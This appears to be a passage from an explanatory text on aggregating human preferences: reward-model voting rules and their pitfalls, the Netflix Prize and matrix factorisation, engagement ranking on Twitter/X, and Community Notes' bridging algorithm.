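Training on the answers written together gave better results than training on PRISM's in 31 of 32 comparisons, across four training methods, two model sizes and four values. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the test shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but not that people who hold these values would like the trained model.

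### Who made the choices

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. This is nearly the opposite of InstructGPT, whose labellers applied the researchers' instructions. In the opening turn of each conversation, annotators chose from four answers by the same Llama model, three generated together and one generated in the ordinary way. In later turns, all four were generated together. Each choice shows which answer the annotator preferred, but not how they would have ranked the other three.

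Two features of the dataset help researchers study disagreement. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM and HH-RLHF had one annotator per prompt. The typical annotator also completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers can follow one person's preferences across many subjects. About two thirds of the choices concern non-English conversations.

Recruiting a representative group was harder than writing varied answers. Of the annotators in India, 69% were men. People over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, so everyone had to know some. Most annotators were also highly educated. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment and identified a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance it by education.

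### How a pooled reward model settles a disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to the choices of people who disagree ranks answers by their Borda count, that is, by how often each one beats the others. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show what this can mean with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Counting how many people prefer each colour to each of the others gives:

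| | Over red | Over green | Over blue | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Blue is the first choice of three people out of five, but red has the highest count because everyone prefers it to green.

A Bradley-Terry fit to these choices gives red a score of 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0. It predicts that 58% of people will choose red over blue, but only 40% do. Optimising a model against these scores enlarges the error. If the base model names each colour equally often, training with β = 10 makes it answer "red" 95% of the time.

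To see why this happens, consider how the loss changes when the score of one answer, y, moves slightly. At the best fit the slope is zero, which requires

sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum of the shares of people who prefer y to z

where both sums run over all the other answers z. In other words, the fit must predict the right total of wins for each answer, but it can get individual contests wrong. Red's actual win rates are 1.00 against green and 0.40 against blue. The fit predicts 0.82 and 0.58, which also add up to 1.40. An answer's predicted total rises with its score, so the answer with the most actual wins must have the highest score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this identity to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

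Red is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. The classic criticism is that it therefore rewards bland answers.

A more serious problem is that pairwise choices don't record how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users then have slightly less to read, but a poorer student may miss out on a place. A different voting rule wouldn't help, because with only two options the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues,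 like Whitfill and Slocum, prove that such choices aren't always enough to determine which option has the higher average value. Ordinary training does identify that option if disagreement acts as the same random noise on every answer, but the Pell Grant matters much more to some students than to others.

They propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The reward model's training data didn't include which criterion each rater had used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Learning ranges and scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13%, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness (66% against 68%).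 Using the average of each range gave 32%, so the improvement came from penalizing answers whose scores were spread out.

### Why the other candidates matter

The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. The ranking also depends on which answers people compare. If red and blue appear equally often among the candidates, red comes first only when green makes up more than a fifth of them. If green starts at a tenth, blue leads. A language model that produces many paraphrases of the green answer could then push green past a fifth and put red first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

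Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but developers must then decide how to measure similarity. Community Alignment obtains its answers by asking for diverse values, which reveals preferences that ordinary sampling hides but also changes which answers each one is compared with. A single reward model trained on the dataset could therefore rank two answers differently from one trained on ordinary samples, even with the same raters.

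Real reward models use one network to score every answer, so they can't set each score independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. This can happen because the weights that fit most of the other comparisons may get this one wrong. The proof shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

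The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue claim to prefer green to red, red's count falls from 7 to 4 and green's rises to 5, so blue wins with 6. To do this, raters need some knowledge of how others will vote, which a paid labeller seldom has but an organised group on a public voting site might.

### Majority votes and cycles

Developers can make the fit reflect majority preferences by changing the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers and train only on the majority's choice. The fit then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. Blue wins two votes, red one and green none, so blue comes first. The drawback is that a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

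Another reply, from Xiao and colleagues in 2025, is that the fit follows majorities if only one person judges each pair, as is usual. Every recorded result is then unanimous, and the fit can match them all if they don't contradict one another. But one person is a poor sample of a divided population. In the colour example, a randomly chosen person has a 40% chance of preferring red to blue, so the recorded "majority" would often be the wrong one.

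Majorities can also contradict one another. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of Ana, who ranks red, blue, green; Bob, who ranks green, red, blue; and Carla, who ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three colours the same score, and in practice small chance differences in training would make the system favour one of them.

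Kaizhao Liu and colleagues proved in 2025 that cycles become almost certain in large problems if preferences are random. For example, if three people rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. With 50 separate sets of three answers, the chance of at least one cycle is 94%. Adding raters makes much less difference than adding answers, because the chance of a cycle in a single set of three answers levels off at about 9%.

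People share tastes, which makes cycles rarer than they would be if preferences were random. A cycle also does little harm if it involves only poor answers and some other answer beats them all. The proof rules out a reward model that reproduces every majority, but it doesn't show how often cycles affect the best answers.

### How much value can be lost

Suppose the aim is to give people the answers they value most on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a training method can fall short:

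distortion = highest achievable average value / average value that the method achieves

They take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the value they could have had. Every person values every answer between 0 and 1, and chooses A over B with probability

σ(η × (value of A − value of B))

Here η measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With η = 10, a person who values A at 1 and B at 0 almost always chooses A. (Gölz and colleagues write η as β, but it is unrelated to optimisation pressure.)

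When people choose this reliably, their choices reveal little about strength of preference. Suppose η = 10 and there are 1,000 possible answers. One has a value of 1 for 4.8% of people and 0 for everyone else. Each of the other 999 has a value of 0.01 for the remaining 95.2% and 0 for the first group. In a contest between the special answer and any other, the small group nearly always picks the special answer, while everyone else picks it 47.5% of the time because they very slightly prefer the alternative. Every contest is therefore an even split, and no method that uses only the totals can identify the special answer, although its average value is five times that of any other.

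This explains the lower limit that Gölz and colleagues prove. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2. Their main results, for large η, are as follows:

| | System free to move any distance | System kept near the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |
| RLHF | Between about η and a multiple of η² | At least exponential in η |
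| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |

So no method can have a better worst case than Nash learning, which is explained below. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF. When the system must stay near the base model, the sizes of the reward scores matter as well as their order, and RLHF's guarantee becomes much weaker. If the two answers in each pair aren't sampled independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, however small η is.

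These guarantees are for the worst-case population, so they don't show that Nash learning would satisfy real users better. The theory also treats one person's 0.8 as equal to another's, which nobody knows how to check.

### Other ways to combine preferences

A maximal lottery avoids cycles by choosing at random. It gives each possible answer a probability, so that on average people like the answer drawn at least as much as one drawn using any other probabilities. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it picks each colour a third of the time. When one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks that answer. In the five-person example that answer is blue, so two of the five people always get their last choice.

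Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a language model. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then have the chatbot compete against versions of itself and reward it for producing the preferred answer. The goal is a system that no rival can beat more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for moving away from the base model, the method's solution is a maximal lottery. It doesn't need a single score for each answer, so it still works when preferences form cycles. But it still pools everyone's choices without regard to strength of preference. According to Halpern and colleagues, adding near-copies of an answer, such as paraphrases, can also change a maximal lottery however close the copies are, although exact copies leave it unchanged.

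A third approach, used by MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), is to protect the group that does worst. Suppose each person in the colour example gets 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Answering "red" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third gives both groups an average of 1.33 points, and no other mixture gives the worse-off group more. The result would be the same if the group that prefers blue had three million members instead of three. A very small group can therefore have as much influence as everyone else together, and somebody has to decide which groups to count.

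Comparing groups in this way also requires more information from each rater. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to tell general indifference from an even split between groups that strongly disagree, but two are enough under certain conditions. Most of the typical annotators in Community Alignment supplied dozens of comparisons.

| Method | Colour it gives | What it assumes | What it gives up |
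|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model (Borda) | Red | Raters differ only by noise | Majority choice; stability when the candidates change |
| Majority vote on each pair (Copeland) | Blue | Enough raters per pair to find the majority | Size of each majority |
| Maximal lottery or Nash learning | Blue | A random answer is acceptable when majorities conflict | A ranking of answers; any say for the minority when one answer beats the rest |
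| Protecting the worst-off group | Red ⅔, blue ⅓ | Known groups with comparable scores | The influence of larger numbers |

None of these rules is neutral, and two of them select red at least some of the time. Bridging, which Community Notes uses, favours answers with support across groups that usually disagree. Developers can also avoid pooling by fitting a separate reward to each user.

### When several answers will do

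Choosing a winner may matter less if people would accept more than one answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) tested this in Malaysia. One person may say the country became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another may say 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A forced choice treats one answer as the loser, even if people would accept both.

The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. Training on a single winning answer for those prompts would discard other acceptable ones.

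This figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more would still have passed on about 80% of prompts. The study therefore shows that people often accept several answers, but not that particular groups agree on particular ones. Ties for first place are also common with three raters, so the apparent winner may depend on how the researchers broke them. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because they show that some losing answers reflected coherent local or practical points of view.

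Community Alignment's annotators had to pick one favourite from four answers, so the data can't show whether they would have been content with the other three. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values*, a 2026 study by Ali and colleagues that Chua and colleagues cite, found that the choice of annotators, the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement can all change how the trained model behaves.

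### More items or more raters?

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between having more prompts judged and having more people judge each one. Researchers at Google have also studied this trade-off. More prompts give better coverage of what users ask, and if raters broadly agree, one judgement per prompt is usually the best use of the budget.

Collecting one judgement per prompt doesn't show whether raters disagree. Suppose people choose A over B in 60% of all judgements. This could mean that people split 60 to 40 on every prompt, or that everyone chooses A on 60% of prompts and B on the rest. The data would look the same in both cases with only one rater per prompt. A second rater would distinguish them, because the two raters would agree on 52% of prompts in the first case and on all of them in the second.

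Two raters are enough to estimate overall disagreement, but finding the majority view on a particular prompt takes many more. The table assumes a budget of about 10,000 judgements and a true split of 60 to 40.

| Raters per prompt | Prompts covered | Chance that the sample finds the true majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 60% |
| 3 | 3,333 | 65% |
| 25 | 400 | 85% |
| 101 | 99 | 98% |

Community Alignment combines the two approaches. It has at least ten annotators for each of its 2,582 shared prompts, and a much wider range of prompts that annotators wrote themselves. Ten annotators can show that a prompt is divisive, but if the wider population is split 60 to 40, they are often too few to show which side is the majority.

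## The Netflix Prize and Twitter's timeline: learning from ratings and from clicks

A pooled reward model ranks answers the same way for everyone, while collaborative filtering can give different recommendations to people who disagree. Early collaborative filtering systems helped people choose what to read. Tapestry (1992) let people filter documents by their colleagues' recorded reactions, and GroupLens (1994) used ratings from readers with similar opinions to predict how much someone would like a newsgroup post. The method became much better known in 2006, when Netflix, then an online DVD rental company, made it the subject of a public contest.

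### The Netflix Prize

Netflix released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that some 480,000 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered $1 million to the first team to beat its own system, Cinematch, by 10%. Teams had to predict about 2.8 million further ratings, which Netflix kept secret. It scored them by root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √(average of (actual rating − predicted rating)²)

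Squaring makes large mistakes count for more. Four predictions that each miss by one star have an RMSE of 1. If three are exactly right and the fourth misses by four stars, the average miss is the same but the RMSE is 2.

Predicting each film's average rating for every user gives an RMSE of about 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.95, and teams took almost three years to reach the target of about 0.86. In September 2009 a merged team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, won with an improvement of 10.06%. A rival team matched its score but submitted 20 minutes later.

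### Predicting a rating with matrix factorisation

Older methods looked for neighbours, meaning customers with similar ratings, and recommended what they had enjoyed. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain the approach that did better in the contest, which they helped to win. It describes every customer and every film by a short list of numbers, or factors, and predicts

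rating = μ + b(film) + b(user) + p(user) · q(film)

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The two b terms, called biases, measure how far the film's and the user's ratings tend to be from that average. The last term multiplies each of the user's factors, p, by the film's matching factor, q, and adds up the results.

In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than the average film, and Joe, a critical viewer, gives 0.3 less than the average customer. The prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic*, based on these biases alone, is therefore 3.9 stars. The user's bias corrects for how harshly or generously that person rates.

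We can now add two invented factors, romance and spectacle. Suppose *Titanic* has 1.2 for romance and 0.8 for spectacle. Joe dislikes romance and mildly enjoys spectacle, so suppose he has −0.5 and 0.25. The last term is −0.5 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.4, so the prediction falls to 3.5 stars.

Nobody has to supply these numbers. The system finds the biases and factors that minimise

loss = Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all biases and factors)

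The first sum covers only the known ratings, which in Netflix's data were about 1.2% of possible customer-film pairs. With so few ratings, a model could fit chance variation as if it reflected taste. The second term, the regularisation penalty, discourages this by pulling every bias and factor towards zero. Suppose a film has a single rating, two stars higher than the rest of the formula predicts. Without the penalty, the film's bias would be 2. With λ = 1, it would be 1, or about 1.9 if the film had 20 such ratings. Developers choose the value of λ that gives the best predictions for ratings left out of the fit.

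A common way to fit the model is to go through the ratings one at a time and correct each error slightly. If Joe gives *Titanic* four stars, the prediction of 3.5 was 0.5 too low. Each of Joe's factors changes by the product of a small step size, the error and the film's matching factor, and the film's factors change in the same way. With a step size of 0.1, Joe's factors become −0.44 and 0.29, and the prediction rises to about 3.6 (ignoring the penalty and the changes in the biases).

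The factors come without labels, but people can often interpret them. In the Netflix data, one factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious films with strong female leads, and another from formulaic mainstream films to quirky independent ones. Community Notes uses a modified version of the same formula.

More detailed models predicted better, especially when they allowed for change over time, since a customer who used to give an average film four stars may now give it three. The team's earlier prize-winning entries combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most from factor models. Koren (2009) reports in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that the team improved the baseline predictions further for the final entry, which also improved the models built on them.

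### The ratings people don't give

Netflix tested the predictions only on films that customers had rated. A recommender mostly needs predictions for the other films, which customers may have skipped because they expected to dislike them.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, measured the difference on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, where listeners could rate songs from one to five stars. In 2006, the researchers asked listeners to rate ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000. They analysed ratings from 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten songs on the list by choice. The random songs received four or five stars far less often than the songs listeners had chosen to rate. Most listeners knew they were selective. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs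 they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

With random ratings from 400 of these listeners, the researchers could estimate the chance that a rating appeared in Yahoo's ordinary data, depending on how many stars the listener would give:

| Listener's opinion of the song | Chance that Yahoo has the rating |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
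| 5 stars | 22.5% |

These chances reflect both which songs people hear and which they bother to rate. If listeners' opinions of all songs were spread evenly from one to five stars, their average would be 3, but the ratings in Yahoo's data would average 4.4.

Statisticians call such ratings "missing not at random", because the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. The loss for matrix factorisation leaves out unknown ratings, so it doesn't account for this. Marlin and colleagues tested the consequences with a different model, which sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes. They trained it on about 218,000 ratings that listeners had chosen to give. Its predictions for the random songs were off by 1.21 stars on average. When they added the five probabilities from the table to the model, the average error fell to 0.71.

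The improved model treats a missing rating as slight evidence that the listener wouldn't love the song. If opinions are evenly spread, a missing rating lowers the chance of a five-star opinion from 20% to 17%. Each missing rating reveals little, but the average listener had rated only about 22 of the 1,000 songs, leaving nearly 980 missing ratings for the model to use.

The remedy depends on having some ratings of random items. When the model had to learn the five chances largely from the ordinary data, it treated almost all the missing ratings as two stars, and most of the improvement disappeared. But ratings of random items from 400 listeners were enough to correct the predictions for thousands of others. Active learning can benefit from a few random questions for the same reason.

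Netflix's data also had a much higher share of good ratings than the random songs did. The comparison is loose, because people may choose films more carefully than songs. But the winning RMSE measures errors on films that customers had picked, and errors on other films could well be larger.

### Popular items and feedback loops

Regularisation gives well-known films an advantage. In the earlier example, a film with 20 enthusiastic ratings gets a bias of 1.9, while an equally good film with one enthusiastic rating gets 1. Caution about a single rating is sensible, but if the system then recommends the well-known film, that film collects more ratings while the other stays obscure.

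Popularity matters even more when a system counts plays or clicks. Suppose two equally good songs have 11 and 10 plays, and the site puts the more popular one first. If the song in first place gets 60% of the next 1,000 plays, the totals become 611 and 410. A system trained on these totals would predict that people clearly prefer the first song, although its lead came from one extra play and the better position that play gave it.

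*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated what happens when recommenders keep learning from choices they have influenced. At every step, each of 100 simulated users picked one item, and ten new items arrived. Users' choices depended on how much they expected to enjoy an item and how high it ranked in their recommendations. A user would choose the tenth-ranked item over the first only if they expected to enjoy it more than six times as much.

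The researchers compared four recommenders with random recommendations and with an ideal system that had access to everyone's true tastes. The four used overall popularity, the items' attributes, social connections or matrix factorisation. The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number at least one had picked. Two users who each picked 20 items and had 10 in common would score 10/30, or 0.33.

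When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike at first, but the effect faded. When they were retrained at every step, all four made users more alike than the ideal system did. The effect grew with each round of training, but users didn't gain more value from the items they picked. Users who lost the most value compared with the ideal system also tended to become the most like their nearest neighbours. Matrix factorisation made users about as similar as attribute-based recommendation did, but it concentrated their choices on fewer items.

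The simulation probably understates what recommenders can contribute. Its users already knew, on average, 98% of the value an item would give them, so they could learn little from even a good recommendation, while a bad ranking could still distract them. Real listeners often discover music they would never have looked for. But however much users already know, any system that treats choices it influenced as evidence of their taste can reinforce its earlier guesses. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reduced the problem by reweighting the training data, which made users less alike and increased the value they got.

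### What Twitter's timeline chose for people

Netflix later replaced its star ratings with thumbs up and down, and came to see ranking films as its main task. Social media companies rely even more on behaviour. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including reposting a tweet, staying on it for at least two minutes, and replying to it, whether in delight or anger.

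In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), later published in *PNAS Nexus*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested which tweets this ranking selected. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each user and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They used this chronological timeline as a baseline, since users might see angry tweets simply because they follow angry accounts.

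Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to political opponents and how the tweet made them feel about each side. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological timeline, in standard deviations.

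| What participants judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

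If anger followed a bell curve in both timelines, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a tweet chosen by the algorithm was angrier than a chronological one about 63% of the time. The algorithm also selected tweets that expressed more sadness and anxiety. Readers felt more of every emotion the study measured, including happiness, when they read the algorithm's selections. Separate labels of the tweets' content from GPT-4 led to similar conclusions.

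Overall, people liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, but they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological timeline. Economists would call that a revealed preference, because it comes from what people do, whereas the participants' survey answers are stated preferences.

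Engagement and survey answers can both mislead. Someone may stay on a post because it is upsetting, much as a chatbot's user may give a thumbs-up to flattery and regret it later. People may also say in a survey that they want less political anger because that answer sounds respectable. Milli and colleagues found that the two measures can disagree about the same feed, so a company that optimises engagement can't assume that it is giving people what they would ask for.

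### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from each participant's answers. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. This timeline contained the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets, with ties broken at random.

Compared with Twitter's selection, the new timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the timelines.

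Ranking a feed by people's stated wishes may therefore make it both calmer and more one-sided. Some researchers argue that engagement mainly captures impulsive reactions, and that asking people to reflect should make them favour their own group less. A study of Facebook found this pattern for race and religion, but Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics, where people seem to favour their own side deliberately.

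A small change to the rule may help. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, the timeline contained much less hostility and didn't show people more from their own side. Breaking ties this way doesn't override anyone's stated preference, since it only chooses between tweets the user rated equally.

The third timeline was drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of them selected for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool, which might include civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. Platforms rarely know what users want to see, since few people answer surveys or press a "Do not recommend" button. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's American users overall. The chronological timeline isn't a neutral baseline, because the algorithm influences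 which accounts people follow.

The audit measured reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes in attitude. In 2023, Guess and colleagues published experiments that changed how people's Facebook and Instagram feeds were ranked. They found no significant effect on hostility between parties, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. This is evidence against a large effect on individuals over a few months. But such experiments can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people might then write different posts.

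### What X has published about its ranking

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, has published its ranking code in several stages. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* describes the 2023 release, which left out important details. In one file, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that the company promised to keep the code up to date but didn't do so until it released a new version in January 2026.

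The new system finds candidate posts both from accounts a user follows and from elsewhere. A model based on xAI's Grok then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, and X describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions:

score = Σ weight × predicted probability of the action

In August 2026, X added the weights it actually uses. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report, gives these among others:

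| Action by the user | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send in a private message | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

X explained that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not counts of what other people have done. It explained this after some people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X also said that a like is, on average, more than 1,000 times as likely as a report. Predicted reports therefore typically subtract less than half as much from a post's score as predicted likes add.

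The weights can still rank a post that provokes people above one that pleases them, because the formula doesn't distinguish angry replies from friendly ones. Suppose a user has an 8% chance of liking one post and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. That post scores 0.5 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.002 = 0.05. A second post has a 2% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply from the same user, which gives 0.085. Even after subtracting 0.023 for a one-in-10,000 chance of a report, the second post scores 0.062 and ranks higher.

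Muting an author or marking a post "not interested" comes closer to a stated preference, and both have large negative weights. The weights alone don't show whether these penalties offset the reward for angry replies, because that also depends on the model's predictions. The audit by Milli and colleagues doesn't settle this either, since it tested the system Twitter used in early 2023.

X also adjusts the scores, which counteracts some of the problems with popularity and repetition. It lowers the score of each additional post by the same author in a feed, and a separate step spreads out similar posts. Under the published settings, recent posts by authors with up to 1,000 followers can move up to around 15th or 16th place if few people have seen them, which lets the system learn how people respond to them.

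The release includes the model's training code, with synthetic data and smaller versions that outsiders can run. They can inspect the method, but the release doesn't prove that X runs the same code on its servers. In July 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the company's entire codebase after a security review and to let outside reviewers check that it matches the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The published weights may also change quickly. In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes, meant to make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies.

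## Community Notes: rewarding agreement across a divide

Twitter's timeline ranked posts by the reactions they were likely to provoke, and it showed angrier posts than a chronological feed did. The company's Community Notes system works on the opposite principle. Users write short notes that correct a post or add context, other users rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach known as bridging. When Twitter made the notes visible to all American users in 2022, it said such systems aim to overcome the "bias toward division" of ranking by engagement.

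The system began in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), X accepts only contributors who have confirmed a phone number, have never broken its rules and have used the site for six months or more. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems, and Meta has ended professional fact-checking in the United States.

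### How the score discounts one-sided support

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how the system combines these ratings. It uses matrix factorisation, as the Netflix Prize teams did, but with only one factor for each rater and each note:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

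As in the Netflix formula, μ is the average and i(rater), the rater's intercept, accounts for how generously that person rates. The factor f(rater) is the person's position on a scale, and f(note) measures how strongly the note appeals to people at one end of it. The system infers raters' positions from their ratings, without being told their politics, and puts people close together if they tend to like the same notes. The scale typically matches political orientation, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

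Netflix wanted the predicted rating, but Community Notes uses only the note's intercept, i(note), as its score. The intercept measures how much people like the note beyond what their generosity and position explain, and it is the same for everyone.

For example, take eight raters at +1 and two at −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the average, the raters' intercepts and any penalties. The best fit then matches each side's approval rate exactly:

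i(note) + f(note) = approval rate at +1

i(note) − f(note) = approval rate at −1

Adding the two equations shows that the note's intercept is the average of the two approval rates. Now compare two notes:

| | Liked at +1 | Liked at −1 | Total | Factor | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bridging note | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 10 | −0.125 | 0.875 |

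Both notes have eight votes, so a rule that adds up votes over all raters, as the Borda count does, can't separate them. Bridging separates them because it gives the two raters at −1 as much combined influence as the eight at +1. Each rater at −1 therefore counts four times as much as a rater at +1, so a small group can block a note that most raters like.

X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40. The one-sided note would pass in this simplified example, but the real model also accounts for the overall average and the raters' generosity. If these add up to 0.3, the one-sided note's intercept falls to 0.2 and the bridging note's falls to 0.575, so only the bridging note appears.

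The example also assumed that both sides had rated each note. If only one side has, the fit can't tell whether the note is good or merely partisan. The penalties in the loss settle the question:

loss = Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (squares of intercepts) + 0.03 × (squares of factors)

The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the fit uses factors to account for as much of the ratings as it can. Suppose five raters at +1 all like a note, and the average and their generosity account for 0.3 of each rating. The remaining 0.7 could come from the note's intercept, its factor or both. The sum is smallest with a factor of 0.57 and an intercept of 0.11. With equal penalties, the intercept would be about 0.33. Because the sum includes the penalties once for every rating, more approval from raters at +1 doesn't raise the score, so a note can't pass on the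 support of one camp, however large.

The penalties are less effective against notes that appeal to raters near the middle of the scale, because those raters' positions explain little of what they like. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

The 2022 version fitted the model twice. After the first fit, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with writers of poorly rated notes. This removed about half of the raters. The filter removes careless raters but may also remove people who were right when the consensus was wrong.

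### What the pilot found

In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users and showed some of them misleading tweets with notes attached. Users who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than users who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful.

The researchers used this survey to choose between algorithms, so the winner's result may have been partly luck, as with the best of many versions tested on Chatbot Arena. In a new survey with new notes in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. That estimate is more reliable, although the bar for including notes in the survey was lower than the bar for showing them on Twitter. The April survey didn't repeat the comparison with the earlier rule.

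Notes reduced Democrats' and Republicans' agreement with misleading tweets by about the same amount. But although raters who usually disagree had agreed on the selected notes, nearly 80% of Democrats found them helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. In a separate experiment during ordinary use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the annotated posts.

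### Most notes never appear

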